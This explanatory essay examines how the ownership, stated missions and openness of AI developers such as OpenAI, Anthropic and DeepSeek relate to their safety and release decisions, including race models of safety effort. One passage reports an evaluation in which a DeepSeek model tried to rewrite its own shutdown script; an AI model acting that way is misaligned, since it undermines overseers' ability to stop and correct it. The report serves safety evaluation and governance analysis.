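# How the motives and ownership of AI developers affect their governance, openness and release decisions

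## Who owns AI developers, what they say they want, and what openness means

An AI developer is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence models, such as the ones behind the ChatGPT and Claude chatbots. Companies train most of the well-known models, though charities, universities and governments train some. The leaders of these organisations give different reasons for training models. Some want to advance knowledge, some want the technology to benefit humanity, most want or need to make money, and governments often want national strength. Researchers in AI governance, the study of the rules and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, ask whether these differences affect how much effort a developer puts into safety, what it publishes, and whether it releases a model.

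The terms "owner" and "open" need care when applied to AI developers. An "owner" may be the person who receives the profits or the person who can dismiss the chief executive, and in AI companies these are often different people. "Open" has at least six meanings. A company's stated purpose also may or may not determine its decisions.

### Control rights and earnings rights

A share in a company usually gives its holder earnings rights and control rights. Earnings rights are a claim on the company's profits and on the value of its shares. Control rights are the power to appoint and remove directors, who supervise the managers, and to approve or block major decisions. In the simplest company, both are proportional to the shares held, so someone with 10% of the shares has a claim to 10% of the earnings and has 10% of the votes.

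Control of a company and a claim on its profits need not go together. Suppose a founder keeps 10 of a company's 100 shares, with ten votes each, and investors hold the other 90, with one vote each. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%, but receives only 10% of any profit. The investors receive the other 90% but cannot win a vote that the founder opposes. Similarly, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Facebook's owner, Meta, controls more than half of the company's votes with less than 15% of its shares. Such arrangements used to be unusual. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

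Voting power can be completely separate from any claim on profits. At Anthropic, which makes Claude, the founders' holding company has a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes but no claim on profits. Business partners such as Amazon and Google have a class of stock with almost no votes, though it does carry a claim on profits.

According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the October 2025 restructuring left the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation with 26% of the company's stock, Microsoft with about 27%, and staff and other investors with the rest, but the foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Its stake has since fallen to about 22.5%, and it still appoints all the directors. Equity and control are easy to confuse. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrote that the nonprofit "ceded 74% control" in the restructuring,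 but the 74% is a share of the equity.

### Forms of owner

A listed company sells its shares on a stock exchange to anyone who wants them, and must publish regular accounts. A private company's shareholders are founders, staff and invited investors, and outsiders see much less of its affairs.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a declared public purpose and the people its conduct affects. The directors largely decide how to strike that balance. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the law of Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, gives the board "legal latitude" to do so. A PBC can be private, like OpenAI, or publicly traded, as Anthropic has been since November 2026.

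A nonprofit may earn a surplus but may not distribute it to owners. Its board members cannot take a share either, as The Fletcher School's *Does AI Serve Society or Shareholders* explains. But when a nonprofit owns a for-profit company, investors in that company can take profits, though they typically have no say in choosing the nonprofit's board.

Universities are funded by a mix of fees, grants and public money. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, observed that academics depend less than firms on keeping ideas to themselves and have a strong culture of sharing them. He added that universities also take out patents, possibly to earn revenue, as firms do.

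A state body is a ministry, public laboratory, fund or company that answers to a government. States also buy stakes in private developers, and these stakes are easy to overstate. Liang Wenfeng founded the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2023 with profits from his hedge fund, according to Griessel's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (2026). DeepSeek first took outside money in 2026. In *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which retells The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, the Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported that state investors contributed 2% of the first round and 27% of the second.

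These are percentages of the money raised, and the state's share of the company is far smaller. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reported that the first round raised about 50 billion yuan and valued DeepSeek at about 400 billion. The round therefore bought about an eighth of the company, and the state's 2% of the round bought about 0.25%. The second round raised 105.5 billion yuan. If DeepSeek's value had not risen between the rounds, 27% of that sum would have bought a little under 6% of the company, and at a higher valuation it would have bought less. The founder, Liang, kept control of the company's direction by putting about 20 billion yuan of personal money into the first round.

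A government can also constrain a developer without owning shares in it. In *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) describe a US Department of Homeland Security order restricting DeepSeek's access to federal civilian procurement, and a Chinese proposal to make developers seek approval before they share frontier models abroad.

### Stated aims and guiding aims

AI developers commonly have four kinds of aim. The first is knowledge, which includes understanding intelligence and using AI to do science. The second is benefit to humanity. Anthropic and OpenAI both state this aim in their missions, and Anthropic's is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The third is profit, and the fourth is political or military power, either for a state or for a person who wants influence over one. Most developers hold several of these aims at once. For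 example, a laboratory that wants to cure diseases also needs money to pay for its computers.

A developer's stated aim is the purpose it declares in public. Its guiding aim is the one it follows when its aims conflict. Outsiders usually can't tell the two apart. If a safer product also sells better, a company that cares only about profit and one that cares only about humanity will both build it. The difference shows when aims conflict, for example when two more months of testing would let a rival launch first.

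Developers may declare aims that don't guide them, since a PBC has to name a public purpose and a noble mission helps with recruiting and with regulators. But one remark attributed to Liang deserves more weight. One of Jiang's sources said that Liang told investors, before the first round closed, that DeepSeek wanted to do whatever would make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. The account is second-hand and anonymous, but people asking for billions of yuan do not usually tell investors that they are interested only in research, so the remark is better evidence of a guiding aim than a line on a website would be.

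The people in an organisation, such as its founders and investors, may also want different things. "The developer's aim" is shorthand for the outcome of their disagreements.

### What "open" can mean

Bostrom separated openness about source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals, and treated each as a matter of degree. Even the most open laboratory of 2016, he pointed out, could have gone further by putting webcams and microphones in its management meetings. His list predates the large models whose weights are now what most people have in mind when they call a model open. Brought up to date, it runs roughly as follows:

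- Published research: papers that explain methods and results.
- Code: the programs that train or run a model.
- Weights: the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them, and enough hardware, can run and alter the model without asking the developer.
- Data: the text, images and other material that the model learned from.
- Disclosure about capabilities and risks: what the model can do, how the developer tested it and what went wrong.
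- Disclosure of goals: what the developer is trying to build, and why.

A developer can release a model's weights without the data, which lets people use the model but not find out what it learned from, or publish a detailed safety report on a model that nobody can download. The Open Source Initiative's demanding definition of open source AI requires four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, notes that many firms claim openness on only some of these counts and set their own conditions. The licence for Meta's Llama models, for instance, is relatively permissive but still has limits. Critics call this practice "open washing". Foster takes the criticism seriously but argues that even partial openness lets other firms cut costs, build skills and perhaps catch up.

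A policy that DeepSeek published on 3 December 2026 shows how much the different kinds of openness can differ. DeepSeek offers its models both as a hosted service and as weights to download. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that each channel now needs its own approval. This is because DeepSeek can add safety filters to a model it hosts, but the downloaded weights don't include them. In an outside evaluation by Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. DeepSeek will therefore test models without filters before it releases their weights.

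How strict DeepSeek's release conditions are depends on how a model compares with others in four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that DeepSeek can release a model that is weaker than the strongest existing open one, but needs documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin to release one at the global frontier in any of the four areas. DeepSeek has not committed to publishing it all, so the public could get the weights of a very capable model but only part of the evidence that releasing them is safe.

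Developers therefore can't be ranked on a single scale of openness, and some kinds of openness are more welcome than others. Bostrom thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good in both the short and the long run, but worried that openness about code, science and possibly capabilities could make a race between developers closer and crowd out safety work that takes time.

### Ten developers at the end of 2026

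| Developer | Owner | Stated aim | Weights of the best model open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private PBC; a nonprofit foundation, Microsoft, staff and other investors hold the shares | Artificial general intelligence that benefits all of humanity | No |
| Anthropic | Listed PBC; founders, staff, business partners and the public hold the shares | Responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit | No |
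| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, Google's listed parent company | Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity | No |
| Meta | Listed company; Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone | Varies by model; Llama weights are open, with licence limits |
| xAI | SpaceX, a listed company in which Elon Musk has extra votes | Understand the universe | Varies by model; some older Grok weights are open |
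| DeepSeek | Private company; its founder, Tencent, the battery maker CATL, state funds and others hold the shares | Artificial general intelligence | Yes, with new conditions for future models |
| Alibaba | Listed company | Make it easy to do business anywhere | Varies by model; Qwen4-35B-A3B is open |
| Mistral | Private French company | Put frontier AI in everyone's hands | Yes |
| Ai2 | US nonprofit; Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen set it up | AI research for the common good | Yes, with data and code |
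| Apertus | Two Swiss public universities and the national supercomputing centre | An open, multilingual model as public infrastructure | Yes, with data and code |

Artificial general intelligence, which appears twice among the aims, means AI that matches the full range of human abilities. Where the last column varies, the company opens some models and keeps others closed. Alibaba's decision to open a mid-sized model in December 2026 does not commit it to either opening or withholding its largest model.

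### Why cause is hard to establish

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say they want to benefit humanity, and all withhold the weights of their best models. Ai2 and the Swiss institutions, which have no shareholders, release weights, data and code together. These patterns alone do not show that humanitarian missions or shareholders make developers secretive, because the developers' models also differ in capability. The three companies have some of the strongest models in the world and the two public-interest projects do not, and a stronger model is both worth more money and more dangerous if misused. DeepSeek's policy applies different rules to weak and strong models, even though the owners and the aim are the same.

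Ten developers is also a very small sample. Six forms of ownership and four kinds of aim make 24 combinations, and most would be empty even if the developers were spread evenly across them, which they are not.

With so few cases, the timing of a decision is a misleading guide to its cause. State investors supplied a much larger part of DeepSeek's money in October 2026 than before, and in December the company put conditions on releasing its most capable weights. These events fit the view that governments make developers more secretive, but the policy also came about a week after Concordia AI's evaluation and less than two months after the Chinese government proposed its controls on sharing models abroad. Any of these might have been enough to prompt the policy, or DeepSeek might have written the same one without them.

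The effects of a developer's aims and its legal form are hard to separate because founders usually choose both. The people who started Anthropic in 2021 had left OpenAI over disagreements about safety, and they set up their new company as a public benefit corporation (PBC). If Anthropic is more careful than a conventional company would be, the legal form may be the reason. It may equally be that the kind of people who choose that form would have been careful under any other. It would help to study a developer whose ownership changed while its aims stayed the same.

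OpenAI's ownership and stated mission have both changed. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit, added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and turned that subsidiary into a public benefit corporation in 2025. Gioino reviewed nine years of its tax filings and counted six changes to the mission. The earliest filings described work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" and a wish to share plans and capabilities openly. The wish to share was gone by 2020. The phrase about financial return stayed in until the filing for 2023, four years after OpenAI began taking investors' money. The filing for 2024 dropped it, along with any mention of safety.

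OpenAI's need for money may have shaped its ownership and aim, rather than the reverse. Investors put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI restructured. Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who first noticed the latest change in how OpenAI's tax filings word its aim, reads it as a sign that profit now ranks above safety. OpenAI says it changed the words to serve the same goal. The dates lend this some support, since its 2018 charter already spoke of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, before the company had any outside shareholders. The tax filings are therefore a poor guide to whether or when its aim changed. Comparing OpenAI's conduct before and after it took investors' money would not settle the question either, because over the same years it also gained hundreds of millions of users, serious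 rivals and far more powerful models.

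## What developers say they want, and how well it predicts what they do

Finding out whether stated aims generally predict conduct requires comparing the two across many developers, because one company's tax filings cannot show a general pattern. Researchers at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, tried this in 2017 and again in 2020 for projects that were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). They defined AGI as AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, a lower bar than matching the full range of human abilities.

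### How the researchers found projects and coded them

Baum (2017) identified 45 active projects in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, and Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) identified 72 in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. Both surveys drew on the field's journal and conference proceedings, older technical surveys and web searches. The 2020 survey also drew on Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A project counted as active if it had put out any visible update in the previous three years.

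They left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the technique behind today's chatbots, unless the project said it was trying to build AGI. There were too many deep learning projects to examine one at a time.

The researchers then "coded" each project, meaning they sorted text into categories that could be counted. They used six categories for aims: benefit to humanity, knowledge, profit, animal welfare, the good of ecosystems, and the good of advanced beings that might include the AGI itself. A project could fall into several. The researchers counted only explicit statements by the project or its team, and ignored the surrounding context and anything a parent company said. A firm that sold a product but never said it aimed to make money was therefore not coded for profit. They found no stated aim for 18 of the 72 projects.

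Even with a strict rule, the survey required a good deal of interpretation. It coded Marcus Hutter's project, AIXI, as humanitarian because Hutter, a computer scientist, had written that human-level AI would have enormous implications for society and was worth pursuing for its benefits. It coded ACT-R, a project at Carnegie Mellon University, as intellectual because the project's website described only academic research and did not mention wider effects. That is close to inferring an aim from context, which the survey did not do for companies with something to sell. It may therefore undercount profit motives more than intellectual ones.

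A project's code counted as open if anyone could download even a small part of its AGI-related programs. Projects were sorted into four categories on safety. "Active" projects had dedicated safety efforts, "moderate" ones acknowledged the problem without working on it, "dismissive" ones called the worries misguided, and the rest had said too little to classify. Below, "engaged" means active or moderate.

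### The 2020 figures

| Projects | Finding | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate | Stated a humanitarian aim | 26 of 45 | 58% |
| Corporate | Stated profit as an aim | 3 of 45 | 7% |
| Academic | Stated an intellectual aim | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| Academic | Had open code | 11 of 15 | 73% |
| Nonprofit | Had open code | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Private company | Had open code | 14 of 39 | 36% |
| Listed company | Had open code | 2 of 6 | 33% |
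| Purely humanitarian aims | Engaged with safety | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| Purely intellectual aims | Engaged with safety | 4 of 11 | 36% |
| Purely corporate | Engaged with safety | 19 of 42 | 45% |
| Purely academic | Engaged with safety | 5 of 13 | 38% |

Only three companies said they wanted to make money, and three others (GoodAI, Vicarious and WILLIAM) explicitly rejected profit as a goal. No project said it sought military advantage or personal gain for its builders. Nine projects had military connections, mostly research grants, and eight of them stated intellectual aims. Fitzgerald and colleagues concluded that the projects and their host institutions, rather than the armed forces, were setting the goals. That may be right, but their coding did not count funders' stated goals, so it could hardly have produced a different answer.

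The clearest difference in conduct is that universities released code for 73% of their projects and private companies for 36%. These figures include some double counting, because four projects, all with open code, belonged to two kinds of institution. Three of them each raise two of the percentages in the table, while FLOWERS, which was part academic and part governmental, raises only the academic one. Without those four, the shares are 9 of 13 for universities (69%), 11 of 36 for private companies (31%) and 2 of 4 for nonprofits (50%). The nonprofit share falls by 17 percentage points because it loses two projects, OpenAI and SingularityNET, and a group that small can't support a conclusion about nonprofits. The gap between universities and companies is more robust, since about half a dozen of the academic projects would have to change category to close it.

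But this gap links code release to the type of institution, and is only weak evidence about the effect of aims. Of the 15 academic projects, 12 stated intellectual aims, which leaves only three for comparison. Curiosity might lead researchers to share code, or universities might reward sharing regardless of their researchers' aims.

The results also depend heavily on where the researchers looked. When they recoded the original 2017 list with the 2020 rules, 23 projects stated intellectual aims and 19 stated humanitarian ones. Adding projects that were active in 2017 but missed by the first search changed the 2017 counts to 28 intellectual and 33 humanitarian, and open code went from a majority of projects (25 of 45) to a minority (32 of 70). Most of the added projects were small private companies, as one would expect from searching a database of companies. The counts changed much less over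 the next three years. In 2020, 26 projects stated intellectual aims, 38 stated humanitarian ones, and 33 of 72 had open code.

The percentage of projects is also a poor guide to where most of the work was being done, because each project counts once, whatever its size. OpenAI and Google's DeepMind were among the four largest, and the biggest teams had more than 100 full-time staff. Of the 72 projects, 30 had about five people or fewer, and some were one person's hobby.

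### Who talked about safety

Projects whose only goal was knowledge were less likely to engage with safety than projects whose only goal was to benefit humanity. Academic projects were slightly less likely to engage with it than corporate ones, despite having no shareholders to satisfy. Baum had found the same pattern in 2017.

Fitzgerald and colleagues suggest that someone who wants to build AGI as an intellectual achievement is likely to see building it as worthwhile in itself, and to pay little attention to its effects. A developer that promises to benefit humanity has at least raised the question of whether it will. A developer with no profit motive has one less reason to cut corners, but that doesn't give it a reason to look for dangers.

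This is weak evidence that companies are more careful. If the researchers had coded one more academic project as engaged, the academic share would have been 6 of 13, or 46%, which is above the corporate share. Coding two more of the purely intellectual projects as engaged would have closed the gap between aims. The 2020 search also found a group of small private companies with various aims that were not engaged with safety, so "corporate" covered both DeepMind and many firms that had said nothing about it. The researchers could not identify any position on safety for 38 of the 72 projects.

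A more basic problem is that the coding relied on what developers said publicly. AGI Laboratory, a small American company, counted as active on safety because it had a detailed ethics page. AGi3 counted as moderate because its founder, Peter Voss, had mentioned "risks and dangers" in an interview five years earlier. Companies have customers to reassure, so they have a reason to publish statements about safety, while a professor may think about safety for years and publish only on cognition. The link between humanitarian aims and safety therefore mostly shows that developers who say they want to benefit humanity also tend to say that safety matters. The coding could not show whether they spend more on safety or would delay a product for it.

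The researchers collected the data for these surveys between June and September 2020, before Anthropic or DeepSeek existed. They checked Alibaba and found no AGI project there. Many of the projects they included worked on designs inspired by human cognition and have little in common with the large models that now lead the field. The figures show how people trying to build AGI described themselves in 2020, but they cannot be used as a count of today's developers.

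One habit has lasted. Of the ten developers compared earlier, eight are companies, and none of the eight gives profit as its stated aim.

### What experts feared in 2009

An older survey asked whether it matters who builds AGI. In *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010) questioned 21 people at AGI-09, a specialist conference held in Washington, DC, in March 2009. They asked participants to imagine that the first AGI able to pass the Turing test, which means conversing well enough to be taken for a person, came from an open-source project, the US military, or a private company focused on commercial profit. For each case, they asked how likely an outcome bad for humanity would be.

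The answers varied widely. Four participants put the chance of a bad outcome above 60% whoever built the system. Only four gave the same estimate for all three developers. The rest thought the developer mattered but disagreed about which one was most dangerous.

Part of the disagreement was that several participants worried mainly about the AGI itself, and others about the people who would control it. If the main danger is a system that nobody can control, a well-meaning owner helps only by being more careful or more competent. If the main danger is misuse, the owner's aims matter a great deal, and releasing the code widely could either protect against a single bad owner or help many bad owners. People who agree on all the facts about a developer can therefore still rank it differently, because they disagree about which danger is greater.

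The survey cannot settle the ranking, because it had only 21 participants. More than half were academics, including six doctoral students. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* adds that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic about how soon human-level AI will arrive. The three options also differ in several ways. "Open source" describes how a developer treats its code, "the US military" is an owner, and "a private company focused on commercial profit" specifies both an owner and a motive. A participant who feared the company more than the open-source project might have been objecting to secrecy, shareholders or greed. The question also did not include a company with a public mission, which is how OpenAI and Anthropic now describe themselves.

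### When a stated aim costs something to break

Economists distinguish cheap talk from costly signals. Outsiders can learn something about a developer from a statement if a developer with different aims would lose a lot by making it or by going back on it. "We want to benefit humanity" is weak evidence by this standard, because a firm that cares only about profit can say it as easily as a charity can, and may gain more from it.

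Besides their 72 projects, Fitzgerald and colleagues found 39 others that described themselves as working on AGI but showed little or no sign of doing so. Some may have been working in private, but the researchers suspected that others were using the term to attract attention, for instance from search engines. If some developers misstate what they are building, their statements about their intentions may be unreliable too.

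Developers have more reason to keep to a stated aim when somebody can detect and penalise a breach. US tax law makes this possible for charities, which must describe their mission every year on a form to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax authority. Willison (2026) points out in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the IRS can use this description to judge whether a charity still deserves its tax exemption. The IRS also publishes the forms, so, as The Fletcher School notes, charities have come to use them to explain their purpose to the public.

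Company law can also hold a developer to its stated aims, since a public benefit corporation has to advance the mission it has declared. A contract can do the same. For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft contained a clause that would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. The clause gave some force to the idea that AGI would belong to everyone rather than to an investor. In a separate post, Willison (2026) reported that the clause appeared to end on 27 April 2026.

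A lawsuit against OpenAI might have shown how much a developer would have to pay for abandoning its mission. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024. Musk alleged that Altman and another founder, Greg Brockman, had committed a "breach of charitable trust" by dropping the founding mission and profiting from it, which they denied. According to Fortune (2026), Musk wanted $150 billion in damages, to go to a charitable trust, and asked the court to undo OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

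The jury never reached that question because, after a three-week trial in May 2026, it found that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the case. As Michigan Public (2026) reported, this left undecided whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission at all. The case shows that even an enormous possible penalty for breaking a stated aim can deter very little if only a few people are entitled to enforce the aim and they can miss a deadline.

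Vague wording makes it even harder to hold developers to what they say. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts professor, argues in a passage quoted by Gioino that neither the foundation's mission nor the company's now explicitly mentions safety, so it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it. It is much easier to show that a developer broke a specific promise than that it failed to benefit humanity.

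### Did OpenAI's words move with its structure?

OpenAI is a useful test because it had to restate its mission every year while its legal structure changed twice. If its stated mission followed its structure, the mission should have changed in 2019, with the for-profit subsidiary, and again in October 2025, with the public benefit corporation. Willison compared the filings for 2016 to 2024. Gioino counted six changes among them, but there were five changes, which produced six different wordings.

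| Tax year | Change to the mission | What happened to the structure |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | First wording | Nonprofit since 2015 |
| 2018 | Drops the wish to share plans and capabilities openly | No change |
| 2019 | None | For-profit subsidiary created |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" | No change |
| 2021 | OpenAI will build safe AI itself, where before it would "help the world build" it | No change |
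| 2022 | Adds the word "safely" | No change |
| 2023 | None | No change |
| 2024 | Cut to one sentence, with nothing on safety or financial return | Public benefit corporation, October 2025 |

OpenAI's stated mission mostly did not change when its corporate structure did. OpenAI dropped the promise of openness before it had any investors, and it did not change the mission statement when it created the for-profit subsidiary. The 2021 change may be a late adjustment to running a business, since a company that sells AI has to build it, but a nonprofit laboratory could have written the same thing.

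OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, which contains the last change, was signed on 17 November 2025, about three weeks after the company announced its new structure. So in this one case the wording and the structure changed at about the same time.

OpenAI took the new mission statement almost word for word from its 2018 charter, a public statement of principles, and had already reused it in a December 2024 post about its structure (OpenAI, 2024). For more than six years it had given the public one mission and the tax authority a longer one, and in 2025 it dropped the longer one. The word "safely" had appeared only in the filings for 2022 and 2023, not in every earlier filing as Gioino wrote, though all the wordings before 2024 included the phrase "safe AI technology". In the latest filing's account of the year's achievements, OpenAI still wrote of AI that "safely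 benefits humanity".

It may matter more that the words were dropped from the mission than that they survived elsewhere. In the previous year's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*, OpenAI stated that each of its related organisations was "legally bound to pursue" the nonprofit's mission. Taken literally, this meant that a company with outside investors was legally bound to a mission "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI repeated the statement in its filing for 2024, but by then the mission no longer included the phrase about financial return or mentioned safety. If the mission on the form is the one that binds the companies, OpenAI removed the two parts that an outsider could most easily have invoked. It is hard to say whether this changed how anyone at OpenAI behaved.

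The charter allows a better comparison because it includes commitments more specific than a mission. OpenAI promised that if another project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The suggested trigger was a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI would decide which projects qualified and settle the details case by case, so the pledge was never tightly binding. Still, OpenAI might have to give up its business to keep the pledge, and an outsider could ask whether a given rival met the conditions.

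OpenAI also warned in the charter that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published. It dropped openness from its tax filing the same year. The warning was a better guide than the mission to how open OpenAI would be in later years.

Eight years later, in April 2026, OpenAI published *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which kept the mission almost word for word but did not repeat the pledge to stop competing. Instead, Altman wrote that he expects OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which is a much weaker commitment. The charter is still on OpenAI's website, so the company has not formally withdrawn the pledge. Altman also promised that OpenAI would be open about when, how and why its principles change, but gave no reason for omitting the pledge.

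## How motives change safety effort when developers compete

OpenAI said it made its pledge to stop competing because it worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate precautions. In such a race, a rival could finish first while a developer spends time on safety. Researchers have built mathematical models of this trade-off, and some of these models can be used to study whether a developer's motives affect its safety effort.

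### A race in which caution costs speed

Much of this work builds on the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Once a team has won, the risk depends only on that team's safety level. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

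A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins and the rival's AI works, the team receives 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much worse the team considers a rival's success than its own. A team with *e* = 0 does not mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. All teams have the same enmity towards each other.

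Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. The simplest case is one in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose that all *n* teams have chosen the same *s*, and one of them thinks about lowering it by a tiny amount ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each win that it takes from a rival is worth *s* × *e* to it, because it gets *s* on average from winning and *s*(1 − *e*) from losing.
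- It would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε, so it loses ε/*n*.

The gain and the loss balance when *s* = µ/(*en*). If µ/(*en*) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. Otherwise the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(*en*).

The other two cases differ in what the teams know. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take more risks than strong ones because they need to in order to win. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the danger depends on the gap between the best team and the second best. The leader gives up just enough safety that the second team would gain nothing by undercutting it, so the race is more dangerous when the gap is small.

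The table shows the results of their formulas for µ = 1, where dropping all precautions raises a team's score as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest.

| Teams | Enmity | Disaster risk: nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
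| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk in every column. Adding teams usually increases it. The one exception is when capability matters much more than corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. Extra teams can then reduce the risk slightly. At µ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and it is unlikely that all five teams are weak.

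Ignorance is the safest condition in the model, but the broader claim in the paper's abstract, that danger increases the more teams know about each other, does not always hold. In the first row, the risk falls from 56% to 42% when the teams learn their rivals' capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that this can happen when enmity is low.

The information result also depends on the assumption that even the smallest lead guarantees victory. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, lets luck affect who wins as well. Unless the race was very decisive, public knowledge of capabilities was often safer in its model than private knowledge, because teams that learned they were far apart competed less. The result about enmity held after this change, and also when the losers' carelessness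 could contribute to the risk.

Another objection, from a commenter in *AI arms race*, a forum discussion of the original paper, is that each team in the model chooses its safety level once and keeps it until the race ends, whereas a real laboratory might invest much more in safety if its leaders came to think their own work was about to become dangerous. The model is therefore a better guide to whether enmity raises or lowers risk than to how large the risk is.

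### How a motive becomes a choice

A small example, with numbers that are not from the paper, shows how motives affect safety effort. A developer has one rival, whose safety level is 0.5. If the developer takes every precaution, it wins with probability 0.2. If it cuts its own safety to 0.5, it wins with probability 0.5. Its expected payoff is *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × 0.5 × (1 − *e*), where *p* is its chance of winning.

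| Enmity | Payoff with full safety | Payoff with safety of 0.5 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Full safety |
| 2/3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | Equal |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | Cut corners |

The chance of a disaster is 40% if the developer is careful and 50% if it isn't, regardless of its enmity. A developer with an enmity above 2/3 still prefers not to be careful.

In the calculation, whether a developer wants money or wants to help humanity matters only through the value it places on a rival's success. A company that cares only about profit has high enmity if the winner will take the whole market, and low enmity if second place also pays well. A humanitarian developer has low enmity if it expects its rivals to share the benefits of AI. If it expects them to use AI to oppress people, its enmity may be 0.8, and it will then cut corners just as a profit-seeker with the same enmity would.

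A developer may also distrust a rival's competence. Suppose it has no enmity towards the rival but thinks the rival's safety level is well below 0.5. With the same odds of winning, the developer does better to cut corners if it puts that level below 1/6, because losing would then very likely mean disaster. Believing that a rival is careless has the same effect on the choice as believing that it is wicked, since either belief lowers the value of letting the rival win.

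Armstrong and colleagues' formulas show a similar effect. With two teams that each know only their own capability, and µ = 1, the risk falls to one in three, rather than zero, as enmity disappears. If only one weak team became more careful, it would lose some races to even weaker teams, which take greater risks. Goodwill towards rivals is therefore not always enough if each team expects the others to be reckless.

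### "Better us than them"

Developers that warn about AI and build it anyway often reason that if somebody is going to build it, it should be someone careful. Suppose a developer with safety level *s* is deciding whether to drop out, and a rival with safety level *r* will win if it does. Dropping out is worth *r*(1 − *e*) to the developer. Staying in is worth more whenever *s* is greater than *r*(1 − *e*), as long as the rival behaves the same either way. With no enmity (*e* = 0), a developer that expects a 40% chance of disaster from its own AI should still stay in if it expects a 50% chance from the rival's.

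Dropping out also gives no protection, because a disaster harms everyone. Ordinary investment theory predicts that investors facing extreme uncertainty will wait, yet the United States and China are speeding up. *The Suicide Region* (Tan) tries to explain this with a race in which a catastrophe harms all the competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model in which, above a certain number of firms, each firm keeps racing even though it expects to be worse off if it achieves AGI. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that the firms would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win.

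Defenders of racing add that nobody can make the rivals stop. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 about AI as a contest between the United States and China, called an international safety treaty "fanciful", in a passage quoted in the post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. The post disputes that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The worked example supports the post's position, since a developer with no enmity did better by being careful even against a careless rival.

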